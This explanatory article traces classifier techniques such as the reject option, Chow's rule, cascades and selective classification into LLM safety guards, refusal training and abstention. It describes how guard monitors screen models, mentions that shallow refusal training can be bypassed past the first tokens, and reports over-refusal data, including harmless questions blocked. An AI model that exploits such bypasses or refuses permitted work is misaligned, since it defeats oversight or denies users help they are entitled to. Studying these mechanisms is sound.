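# Classifier techniques from before language models, reused as safety mechanisms

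## What did classifiers do before language models, and what did they assume?

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels. A spam filter labels email as "spam" or "not spam", and a digit reader assigns each image of a handwritten digit to one of ten classes. Long before chatbots, engineers knew that a classifier that always gives an answer will sometimes give a bad one, so they let classifiers decline to answer or pass the input to a person. A classifier that needed little compute could also screen inputs for one that needed more. From about 2022, developers of large language models, the text generators behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, adopted these methods, mostly to keep their models from helping with weapons or cyberattacks and partly to keep them from making up answers. But the methods came with assumptions, and generating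 text for users who are sometimes hostile is very different from reading digits off paper forms.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers produce a score, which a rule then turns into a label. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses the example of a spam filter whose score between 0 and 1 estimates the probability that an email is spam. Whoever deploys the filter picks a threshold, and every email that scores above it goes to the spam folder. With the threshold at 0.5, emails scoring 0.51 and 0.99 both go there, but at 0.95 only the 0.99 email does.

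Such a filter can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a legitimate email in the spam folder, and a false negative is a spam email in the inbox. ("Positive" means only that the classifier found what it was looking for, which in safety work is usually something bad.) Take 1,000 emails, 100 of them spam, with counts invented for illustration:

| Threshold | Spam caught (true positives) | Spam missed (false negatives) | Legitimate email misfiled (false positives) | Legitimate email delivered (true negatives) |
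|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 40 | 860 |
| 0.95 | 70 | 30 | 2 | 898 |

Raising the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The right setting depends on how much harm each error does and how rare the target is. Suppose the 0.5 filter, which looked fine in the table, keeps the same error rates but only one email in 10,000 is spam. Out of a million emails, it catches 95 of the 100 spam messages but misfiles more than 44,000 legitimate ones, which makes it useless.

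### How a language model writes, and where a check can go

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the user's input $q$ and the tokens written so far, $y_{<t}$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. In the notation of *SafeRI* (2026), a paper on intervening during generation, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters:

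$$y_t \sim p_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

The procedure adds the new token to the text and runs the computation again. A 500-token reply therefore takes 500 draws, each dependent on the ones before it, and no step assigns the whole reply a label such as "harmful" or "harmless".

Refusal training works on these probabilities. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further, on harmful requests paired with refusals or by rewarding the replies that raters prefer, until an opening like "I can't help with that" becomes very likely after a harmful request. The resulting tendency is spread through the model's parameters, with no threshold to adjust afterwards. It also seems to be shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argued that the training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply, so anyone who can get the model past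 them may get it to comply. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say that current refusal training is not robust enough to stop misuse by itself, and give this as their reason for adding a separate monitor to Google's Gemini models.

Such a monitor is a guard classifier, a separate model that judges the prompts or responses of the language model it protects. A guard placed before the language model sees only the prompt. A guard placed after it assesses the prompt and the finished response together, as *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes. A guard can also run while the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the AI company Anthropic built for its Claude models. It first checks the prompt alone, then reads the response in batches of tokens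 as they appear, always alongside the prompt.

Many guards are themselves language models, cut down to do a classifier's job. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a guard that receives a text and a question about it, for instance whether the content promotes violence. The text can be a prompt, a response or the two together. The guard ignores every possible next token except "yes" and "no", takes the raw scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ for those two, and computes

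$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If $s$ passes 0.5, the text counts as unsafe. A spam filter works the same way, but a much smaller model produces the score. Developers can also choose the threshold by first deciding what error rate they will accept. In one test, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that the guard would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of exchanges between people and chatbots.

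When the guard raises a flag, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, or stop the reply altogether, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). On some newer models, a flagged request goes to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. From the outside, a block by the guard and a refusal by the model can look alike. Anthropic's guide for developers lists both under the stop reason "refusal", with a separate field that identifies which classifier blocked the request.

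The two are still separate events, and *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) counted them separately. Its test set included 200 unsafe prompts, plus harmless ones written to resemble unsafe ones. Without the filter, the language model answered 178 of the unsafe prompts. The Jev filter blocked 181 of the 200 before the model saw them, which left 19 false negatives. The model could still refuse those, and Jev also checked the response when a prompt's score was borderline. The filter also blocked 24 of the harmless prompts. Refusals were counted by a crude keyword classifier, which made a false positive when it recorded a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

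Live products make the same errors. In June 2026, asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Such errors were partly deliberate, because Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It reasoned that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while blocking a student would only be annoying. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%, though it still blocks some requests that are very probably benign as a safety margin.

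### Old techniques and their new forms

Each of the older techniques has a counterpart in these systems. The reject option lets a classifier decline to label an input, at a stated penalty. A character reader that Chow designed in 1957 had one channel per character and one more for rejection. The counterpart is refusal, in which a language model declines to help because the request looks harmful. Selective classification means answering only the inputs on which the model is confident enough, and measuring error on those alone. Its counterpart is abstention, in which a language model says "I don't know" because it is likely to be wrong. Deferral passes an input to another decision-maker, and its counterpart is fallback, in which a less capable language model answers the flagged request. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute checks every input, and one that needs more checks only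 the inputs the first passes on. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to Viola and Jones's work of 2001 and use it to guard Gemini. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper that reviews how the large developers screen traffic, describes staged guards at Anthropic and OpenAI as well. The [CLS] token, introduced in 2018 with Google's BERT model, is a special token whose internal representation summarises a text for classification. The "safety tokens" of *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) are similar, with internal representations that carry a strong signal about whether the text is safe.

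Some of these techniques fit their safety uses only loosely, and the fit is loosest for refusal. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines the reject option as abstaining when the model is likely to make a mistake. But a language model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent because a correct answer could help someone make one.

### Six assumptions

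The older techniques relied on many assumptions, many of which seemed too obvious to state at the time. A character recognition system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrates most of them. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) reports a test of the system on 2,100 scanned forms, each with 130 handwritten digits. A neural network gave every image ten scores, one for each possible digit, and the highest score decided the label. If that score fell below a threshold, the system rejected the image and left the digit for a person to type in.

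1. Each input gets one decision. The NIST system cut every field into separate images, supposedly one digit to an image, and the network labelled each image once. When the cutting failed and a 5 and a 6 ended up in the same image, the network still gave one label, a 7. Nor does one decision affect the next: Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, call classification "stateless", in contrast to games that unfold over a sequence of moves.

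2. The labels are fixed and agreed. There were ten digits and ten outputs. The database also recorded what each field really contained, so a scoring program could mark every label right or wrong without anyone's judgement. A 3 so badly written that people would read it as an 8 still counted as a 3.

3. Inputs come from the distribution that supplied the training data, and nobody chooses them to cause errors. The first half is standard practice: researchers measure a classifier on test data that they assume to be representative of its later use, as Hendrickx and colleagues note. On the second half, Dalvi and colleagues observed that essentially all data-mining algorithms assumed the data to arise independently of what the data miner does. Their counterexample was spam. Early filters worked well, until senders began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with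 punctuation. When the filters caught up, the senders changed tricks. Methods for data that drift over time do not solve this, because here the drift depends on the classifier itself.

4. Scores track the probability of being wrong. Rejecting low scores helps only if low scores go with errors. The strict form of this is calibration, an agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence, $P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$ from 0 to 1. They found that a small image classifier of an older design came close to this, while a 110-layer network was more accurate and far too confident. Less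 will often do. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that a reject threshold can work with scores that merely rank the inputs correctly.

5. Declining has a known cost, and someone competent takes over. At NIST the someone was a typist who could see the digit in context, and the cost was the typing. Without rejection the system labelled 94% of digits correctly; with 15% rejected, it was right on 98% of the rest. Garris and Wilson's detailed figures allow a closer estimate of the bargain. At a 14% rejection rate, of every 10,000 digits, 1,400 go to the typist, and the errors left in the data fall from about 590 to about 145. Some 950 of those 1,400 had been right all along. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the typist's wage and the harm done by a wrong digit, and an office can estimate both. Guo and colleagues give a medical version, in which a diagnosis network with low confidence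 passes control to a doctor.

6. The stages of a cascade rarely miss the same inputs. Suppose two checks each miss one bad input in ten, and either can stop an input. If their misses are unrelated, one bad input in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same ones, it is still one in ten, and the second check has bought nothing. Garris and Wilson ran into this when they replaced the simple threshold with a second neural network, trained on 7,500 correct and 7,500 incorrect outputs of the first to spot its mistakes. They expected an improvement. The second network did no better than the threshold, and slightly worse once rejection rates passed about 20%. It saw only the ten scores that the first network produced, and its verdicts mostly followed the highest of them. Their suggested remedy was to train the checking network on the same inputs as the first, so that it would have information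 the first had not already filtered.

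## When should a system decline to decide?

In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Such a machine magnetised each character, passed it under a read head, sampled the electrical signal at several points and compared the samples with a stored pattern for each character. Noise in the machine's parts and deteriorated print could cause errors. A damaged character, for example, could match two patterns about equally well. In a 1957 paper, Chow worked out how ambiguous a signal has to be before the machine should reject it, and in a 1970 paper he returned to the trade-off between errors and rejections. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

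### Chow's rule

Chow began by assigning a penalty to every outcome, with the lowest for a correct reading, a higher one for a rejection, and the highest for a misreading. Some misreadings can also carry higher penalties than others. Chow remarked that registering a four as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a nine, presumably because a clerk would notice the asterisk. The best machine is the one with the lowest average penalty.

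In the simplest version a correct label costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$. Let $p_{\max}(x)$ be the probability of the most likely label for input $x$. If the machine reports that label, it will be wrong with probability $1 - p_{\max}(x)$, and this is also the expected cost. Rejecting costs $c$ regardless. So the machine should reject whenever

$$1 - p_{\max}(x) \ge c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p_{\max}(x) \le 1 - c$$

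This is Chow's rule. The last step of the proof is that the machine's decision on one input doesn't affect the penalty on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected penalty every time also gives the lowest average. With $c = 0.2$, the machine answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, assume that $c$ is below 0.5. With two labels, a higher $c$ would make declining pointless, since the likelier label always has at least an even chance of being right.

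The argument also applies when errors vary in severity. Soen (2025), in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, gives a rule that works for any measure of loss, under which a system rejects when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss assigned to rejecting. This rule suits text better than digits because a paragraph can be slightly wrong or slightly dangerous.

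### The price of fewer errors

A stricter machine makes fewer errors and rejects more. Chow's 1970 result ties the two together. In the notation of Fukunaga and Kessell, whose 1972 paper is also in Agrawala's volume, let $r(x) = 1 - p_{\max}(x)$ be the risk of error on an input, and let the machine reject when $r(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. If $R(t)$ is the share of inputs rejected and $E(t)$ the share answered wrongly, then

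$$E(t) = -\int_0^t y \, dR(y)$$

The formula describes the effect of lowering the threshold $t$ slightly, which sends more characters to the typist. The machine had about a $t$ chance of misreading each of these characters, so each extra rejection removes about $t$ errors on average. Removing an error therefore takes more rejections as the threshold falls. At $t = 0.3$, another 100 rejections remove about 30 errors. At $t = 0.02$, they remove about two, and the typist handles about 98 characters that the machine would have read correctly.

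The formula also lets an engineer compute the error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any labels, but the probabilities have to be right. When Fukunaga and Kessell simulated a designer who has to estimate the probabilities from samples, the computed error rate was lower than the real one. Chow had assumed known statistics, but he conceded that a realistic estimate of the noise is usually hard to get.

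In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and tried this on remote-sensing images. Suppose a rejection carries a loss of 0.12, so that the classifier answers when its reported probability is above 0.88. On inputs it labels A, it reports 0.90 but is right only 80% of the time. On inputs it labels B, it reports 0.85 but is right 95% of the time. Under Chow's rule, it answers the As, at an expected loss of 0.20 each, and rejects the Bs, which it could have answered at an expected loss of 0.05. Thresholds of 0.95 for A and 0.80 for B would correct both decisions, but choosing them requires labelled data from each class.

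Another approach is to avoid estimating exact probabilities. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that with $c = 0.2$, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. For two labels, it is enough to train one classifier to tell whether the probability of "positive" is above 0.8 and another to tell whether it is above 0.2, and to reject when their answers differ. Sousa and Cardoso (2018), in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option*, point out that if the two classifiers are trained separately, their boundaries can cross, which leaves a region where the probability is classified as above 0.8 but not above 0.2. Their method trains both boundaries together so that they cannot cross.

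### From smudged digits to harmful requests

The same arithmetic applies to a guard classifier deciding what to do with a request to a language model. Suppose that answering a harmful request costs 1,000, blocking a harmless one costs 10, and escalating a request to a human reviewer costs 1. Correct decisions cost nothing, and the reviewer is always right. The figures are invented, and only their ratios matter. If $p$ is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected costs are

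$$\text{allow: } 1000p \qquad \text{block: } 10(1-p) \qquad \text{escalate: } 1$$

Allowing has a lower expected loss than escalating when $p$ is below 0.001, and so does blocking when $p$ is above 0.9. The system should send everything in between to the reviewer.

| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of escalating | Best choice | Best choice with no reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
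| 0.0005 | 0.5 | 9.995 | 1 | allow | allow |
| 0.005 | 5 | 9.95 | 1 | escalate | allow |
| 0.05 | 50 | 9.5 | 1 | escalate | block |
| 0.95 | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | block | block |

Sousa and Cardoso describe the same layout, with a low and a high cut-off and manual review of the cases between them, as a standard approach in fields such as credit scoring.

In the last column there is no reviewer, so the guard must either allow or block. The two choices have the same expected loss when $1000p = 10(1-p)$, at a probability of just under 0.01. The blocking threshold therefore drops from 0.9 to 0.01, and a request that is 98% likely to be innocent gets blocked, even though the losses from a miss and a false alarm haven't changed. An expensive reviewer has the same effect, because escalation is never the best choice when a review costs more than about 9.9. The "safety margin" in Anthropic's biology classifiers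 is what a company would choose under this calculation if it feared a miss far more than a complaint.

A threshold computed from costs requires scores that are accurate probabilities, in this case near 0.001, and not just scores that rank requests correctly. Checking that a score of 0.001 means one harmful request in a thousand would require labeling many thousands of requests with about that score, of which only a handful would be harmful. If the guard reports 0.0005 when the true probability is 0.005, the request goes through at an expected cost of 5, when a review would have cost 1.

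Rarity matters here as it did for the spam filter. Suppose 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, and a guard detects 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so a flagged exchange has a 1.9% chance of being harmful. On a test set that is half harmful, the same error rates would give a flagged exchange a 99.95% chance of being harmful. Someone who judged the guard by that test set would block every flagged exchange, although escalating is the better choice under the costs above.

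With these assumed losses, a guard is worth having even though 98% of its flags are false. With no guard, the ten harmful exchanges produce a loss of 10,000. Blocking every flagged exchange reduces the total to about 5,500, with 5,000 from annoyed users and 500 from the half an exchange the guard misses on average. Escalating every flagged exchange adds about 510 to the same 500, for a total of about 1,010, roughly a tenth of the loss with no guard. If the loss from a miss were 100 instead of 1,000, blocking every flagged exchange would be worse than having no guard, with a total loss of about 5,050 compared with 1,000.

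### Unsure, or sure and unwilling

The worked example contains two ways of not answering. Chow's machine rejects inputs in the middle of the scale, where the evidence doesn't settle which label is right. A safety-trained language model instead refuses when the evidence that a request is harmful is strongest, at the top of the scale. In Chow's terms, this refusal is the action attached to a confident classification of the request as "harmful", so it doesn't count as a rejection.

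Many evaluations, like everyday English, use "refusal" both for abstaining when uncertain and for blocking a request judged harmful. This makes changes in the refusal rate hard to interpret. A digit reader with sharper optics should reject fewer characters, because fewer remain ambiguous. A guard model that gets better at spotting harm should send fewer requests to review, but it may block more. If a company reports only that its model's refusal rate fell from 6% to 4%, readers can't tell whether the model became better informed or more permissive.

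The remedies differ too. Someone who asks an ambiguous question can clear it up by adding context, and a second opinion may settle the matter. Neither helps when the system has correctly recognised a request for a weapon, and inviting the user to rephrase is then an invitation to try again. A model that answers "I can't help with that" in both situations leaves an honest user with no idea whether an explanation would be of any use. (For factual questions, where the model may simply not know, scoring rules that reward "I don't know" raise a related problem of their own.)

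Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for regions where the classes overlap, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data. In safety work, ambiguity arises when a toxicologist and a poisoner type the same sentence about lethal doses. More training on sentences won't separate them, because the input doesn't contain the user's intention. A request in an obscure cipher is novel, but it may be clear once decoded, and training on more examples could help. Hendrickx and colleagues also list inputs built deliberately to mislead the classifier as a source of novelty. If a guard reports only one number for all these cases, a reviewer can't tell from it which problem occurred.

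### What does it cost to refuse a harmless request?

The worked example assigns the same penalty, 10, to every blocked harmless request. Early measurements of over-refusal likewise counted refusals and weighted them equally. XSTest, a test set from Röttger and colleagues, contains harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). OR-Bench, from Cui and colleagues, collects a wider range of prompts that look toxic but aren't, with a harder subset close to the boundary. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual two measures as the shares of harmless and harmful prompts that a system refuses. These rates are useful, but they don't show which users are refused, or how much worse an answer became when the model did not refuse.

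Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both. They compared each of four open models with a copy whose weights others had edited to remove the refusal behaviour. For each language, they used 100 harmless prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset. The languages were English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini judged which of the two replies was more helpful, and the "safety cost" of a language is how often it preferred the edited copy's reply.

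The difference from English, averaged over the five other languages, varied greatly by model:

| Model | Extra safety cost outside English (percentage points) | The same, for replies of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that non-English users consistently bear a higher cost, but their figures support this for only two of four models. For Qwen3, English users bear the higher cost. The researchers attribute this to safeguards that fail to engage in other languages, which gives users of those languages fuller answers but less protection. They checked this by training a smaller Qwen3 model with and without English safety data, and English again had the highest cost.

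The "cost" is more trustworthy as a comparison between languages than as an amount of help lost. In a check on three of the models, covering English, Chinese, Korean and Thai, GPT-5-mini preferred the version with its safeguards intact in about 62% of comparisons, and in 68% of those in English. Removing the refusal behaviour may have damaged the copies in other ways, or the safeguarded replies may have been better. GPT-5-mini was a reasonably reliable judge, agreeing with a native speaker in 88 to 93% of the comparisons where both picked a winner.

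A system can score well on over-refusal and still give some people less complete answers. Refusals accounted for most of the helpfulness lost to safety measures on the hard subset of OR-Bench, but little of it on XSTest and the main OR-Bench set. On those two sets, when both versions answered, the reply judged worse most often lacked practical steps or covered less of the question. The worked example doesn't account for this because it assigns a penalty of 10 to a block and 0 to an answer, however incomplete.

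Models also refuse harmful requests unevenly, depending on which group the request targets. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates asking for abusive content about a group of people. They filled each template with 41 groups in turn and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Llama 3.1 model. Among religious groups, all of the models refused most often for Jews and Muslims and least often for Taoists. Among nationalities, Mexicans ranked in the top three for refusals on every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French ranked near the bottom. For gender, GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference, but the other models complied least often when the targets were transgender people.

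The groups here are the targets of the prompts, not the users, and a low refusal rate means that the model refuses too few attacks on that group. Still, the result is relevant to the assumption that the penalty for each error is known. A developer might decide that abuse of a persecuted minority does more harm than the same abuse of a majority, and set a higher penalty for missing it. That would be a policy people could argue with. It is hard to believe that anyone at these companies decided Taoists should get less protection than Jews. Refusal training has in effect set different penalties for different groups without anyone choosing them.

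Chang and colleagues observe that blunt attempts to correct such errors afterwards do damage. One method they tested, which altered a model's internal activations to adjust its refusals, turned a correct refusal to plan a casino robbery into a step-by-step plan, and a helpful reply about blowing up a balloon into a refusal. Their own system lets the model reply first, estimates from the prompt whether a refusal was appropriate, and steps in only when strong evidence contradicts what the model did. Much as Fumera and colleagues set a threshold for each class, the system has one for allowing and another for refusing, both set separately for each model. When the estimate falls between them, it keeps the first reply. Needless refusals are harder to correct than harmful replies, because the system can replace a harmful reply with a stock refusal but must get the answer to a needlessly refused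 request from the same model that just refused it.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

The methods described so far all classify the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's August 2025 paper on the safety training of GPT-5, questions this approach. Earlier models had learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. According to the paper, this works for openly malicious requests but poorly for dual-use ones in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general explanation is harmless but a detailed protocol may not be. One of the paper's examples is a request for the exact current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a firework mixture from a distance, which could come from a display technician or from someone building a bomb. The earlier model o3 treated the request as innocent and supplied the details. GPT-5 withheld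 them, explained why and offered safer help.

The change lies in what the training rewards. Graders score each reply for safety, according to how far it complies with OpenAI's content policy, and for helpfulness. Helpfulness can mean doing what the user asked, or declining in an informative way and suggesting safe alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores:

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

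The scores in this example are invented and run from 0 to 1. Full instructions in reply to the firework question might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. An explanation of why professionals use certified igniters, and where to find the manufacturer's specifications, might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.6. Training pushes the model towards the third reply. This is still a decision by expected cost, as in Soen's general version of the rule, but with as many options as there are possible replies.

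OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3 and also ran a controlled experiment in which the training method was the main difference. In both comparisons, the new method made models more helpful. It also made them safer, most clearly on dual-use prompts, and their remaining failures were less severe. One would expect less severe failures from a method that no longer relies entirely on guessing the user's intent, because a model that relies on that guess alone has nothing else to limit the damage when it guesses wrong and complies fully.

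This is a real advance in handling the toxicologist and the poisoner, because a grader who cannot see their intentions can still read the reply and judge what a poisoner could do with it. The difficulty is now deciding how much detail is too much, and the honest toxicologist may lose out because a reply that is safe for everyone gives an expert less than they need. OpenAI also wrote the policy and ran the comparisons, so the results show success by its own standard of safety. A score for one reply cannot by itself catch harm that builds up across several individually safe replies. Like earlier refusal training, the method also has no setting to adjust, whereas Chow's engineers could change the penalty for a rejection and reset the machine the same afternoon.

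## Can a language model abstain when it is likely to be wrong?

A factual question usually raises no doubts about intent, so the main reason to decline is Chow's original one, that the system would probably get it wrong. Language models often answer anyway. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

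### Coverage and selective risk

Chow's rule requires a numerical penalty for abstaining. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out that this penalty can be hard to set, for example when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. They prefer to let the user choose an acceptable error rate and have the system answer as many inputs as it can without exceeding that rate.

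Their selective classifier has two parts. One function, $f$, picks a label. The other, $g$, equals 1 if the system answers and 0 if it declines, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. With $\ell$ equal to 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one,

$$\text{coverage: } \phi = E[g(x)] \qquad\qquad \text{selective risk: } R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}$$

Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The table lists ten questions with invented results, sorted from the system's most confident answer to its least. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that question's confidence, so that the system answers that question and all those above it.

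| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.84 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.71 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.52 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.35 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. A user who accepts an error rate of up to 15% would set the threshold at 0.71 and get seven answers, one of them wrong. A perfect ranking would put the three wrong answers at the bottom, and the same user would get seven correct answers. Halving every confidence score would leave the curve unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

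### An error rate with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on ten old questions may fail on new ones. *On the Foundations of Noise-Free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) showed that a system can avoid errors entirely in an idealised case, where the labels contain no mistakes and the true rule is in a known set of candidates. The system answers only when every candidate consistent with its training data gives the same label. The remaining question is how often it can answer.

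Real image classifiers don't meet those conditions, so Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for a small error rate that holds with high probability. Their method takes a trained network and a fresh set of labelled examples. It tries a threshold, counts the $m$ examples that the network would answer and the $k$ it would get wrong, and solves for $b$ in

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

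The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 100 answers without an error, $b$ is 6.7%, because a network that bad would have only one chance in a thousand of such a clean run. With 1,000 answers and no errors, $b$ drops to 0.7%. If $b$ is below the user's limit $r^*$, the method tries a lower threshold to answer more, and otherwise a higher one. (It splits $\delta$ among the thresholds it tries, which loosens the bound a little.) The final selective classifier satisfies

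$$\Pr\{R(f,g) > r^*\} < \delta$$

The probability here applies to the draw of the labelled examples, not to whether any single answer is correct. If a thousand engineers each calibrated the network on their own random sample with $\delta = 0.001$, at most about one should end up with a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while giving an answer for almost 60% of the images. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. When only the first guess counted, the same network answered for only 26% of the images under a 2% limit.

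The equation uses the number of errors on calibration examples to bound the errors on later inputs. This bound is guaranteed only if the calibration examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same distribution, so that both have the same expected mix of easy and hard cases. If a network is calibrated on sharp photographs and then shown blurred ones, its error rate can exceed the limit on every batch even though the mathematics is correct.

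### When the questions change

In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how a question-answering system performs when some test questions come from a different source than its training questions. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers are passages of text taken from Wikipedia. They then tested it on an even mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another collection, drawn from sources such as news articles or trivia. The model was right about 81% of the time on SQuAD and between 40% and 50% of the time on most of the other collections.

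The system's confidence fell on unfamiliar questions, but not enough. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. A single confidence threshold therefore accepted too many unfamiliar questions and rejected too many familiar ones. To keep 80% of its answers correct, the system could answer only 48% of the mixed set of questions, whereas ranking the same answers perfectly by correctness would have let it answer 75%.

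Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, small classifier to predict whether the first model was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. Half of its training data came from SQuAD and half from an outside collection that was never used in the test. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose to 56%. The gain nearly vanished when all the test questions came from SQuAD, or when none did, because equal overconfidence on every question doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence. Chatbots normally get questions on a mixture of subjects, where a confidence of 0.6 can correspond to quite different chances of being right from one question to the next.

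The experiments also used a version of SQuAD that includes questions whose passages contain no answer. Training on these questions did not improve selective answering, and the selective methods were barely better than a trivial baseline at identifying them. Recognizing that one would get a question wrong is apparently a different skill from recognizing that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

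### Confidence in free text

A language model can word one answer in many ways, so the probability of a particular wording is a poor measure of confidence. Suppose a model, asked where someone died, gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.4, "In Lyon" 0.3, "He died in Lyon" 0.2 and "Paris" 0.1. Its most likely reply has a probability of only 0.4, but the three replies that mean Lyon add up to 0.9. Having several acceptable answers also makes marking unreliable. Kamath and colleagues examined 100 trivia questions on which their system had been confident but was marked wrong, and found that 62 of the "errors" were valid alternative answers or stretches of text slightly longer or shorter than the official answer.

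Longer replies can also be partly wrong. Suppose a biography contains ten statements and one is false. A strict grader counts the whole reply as an error, so a system held to a 2% error rate would hardly ever write a biography. If the grader is lenient, the false statement gets through.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoided the wording problem by asking the model about its own answer. The model, one of a family that Anthropic had trained with up to 52 billion parameters, answered a question and then judged whether its answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was the confidence score. Showing the model several of its own attempts before it judged one of them improved the scores. The larger models were also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The team then trained models to predict,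 from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. These predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there, much the same weakness that Kamath and colleagues had found in a far smaller model.

Another approach puts the reject option into the model's vocabulary. Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, added a token, [IDK], and continued training on ordinary text. Normally, training pushes all the probability towards the token that actually comes next. Their version diverts a share $\lambda$ of the target to [IDK] whenever the model prefers some other token:

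$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{correct token})}{p(\text{model's top choice})}\right)$$

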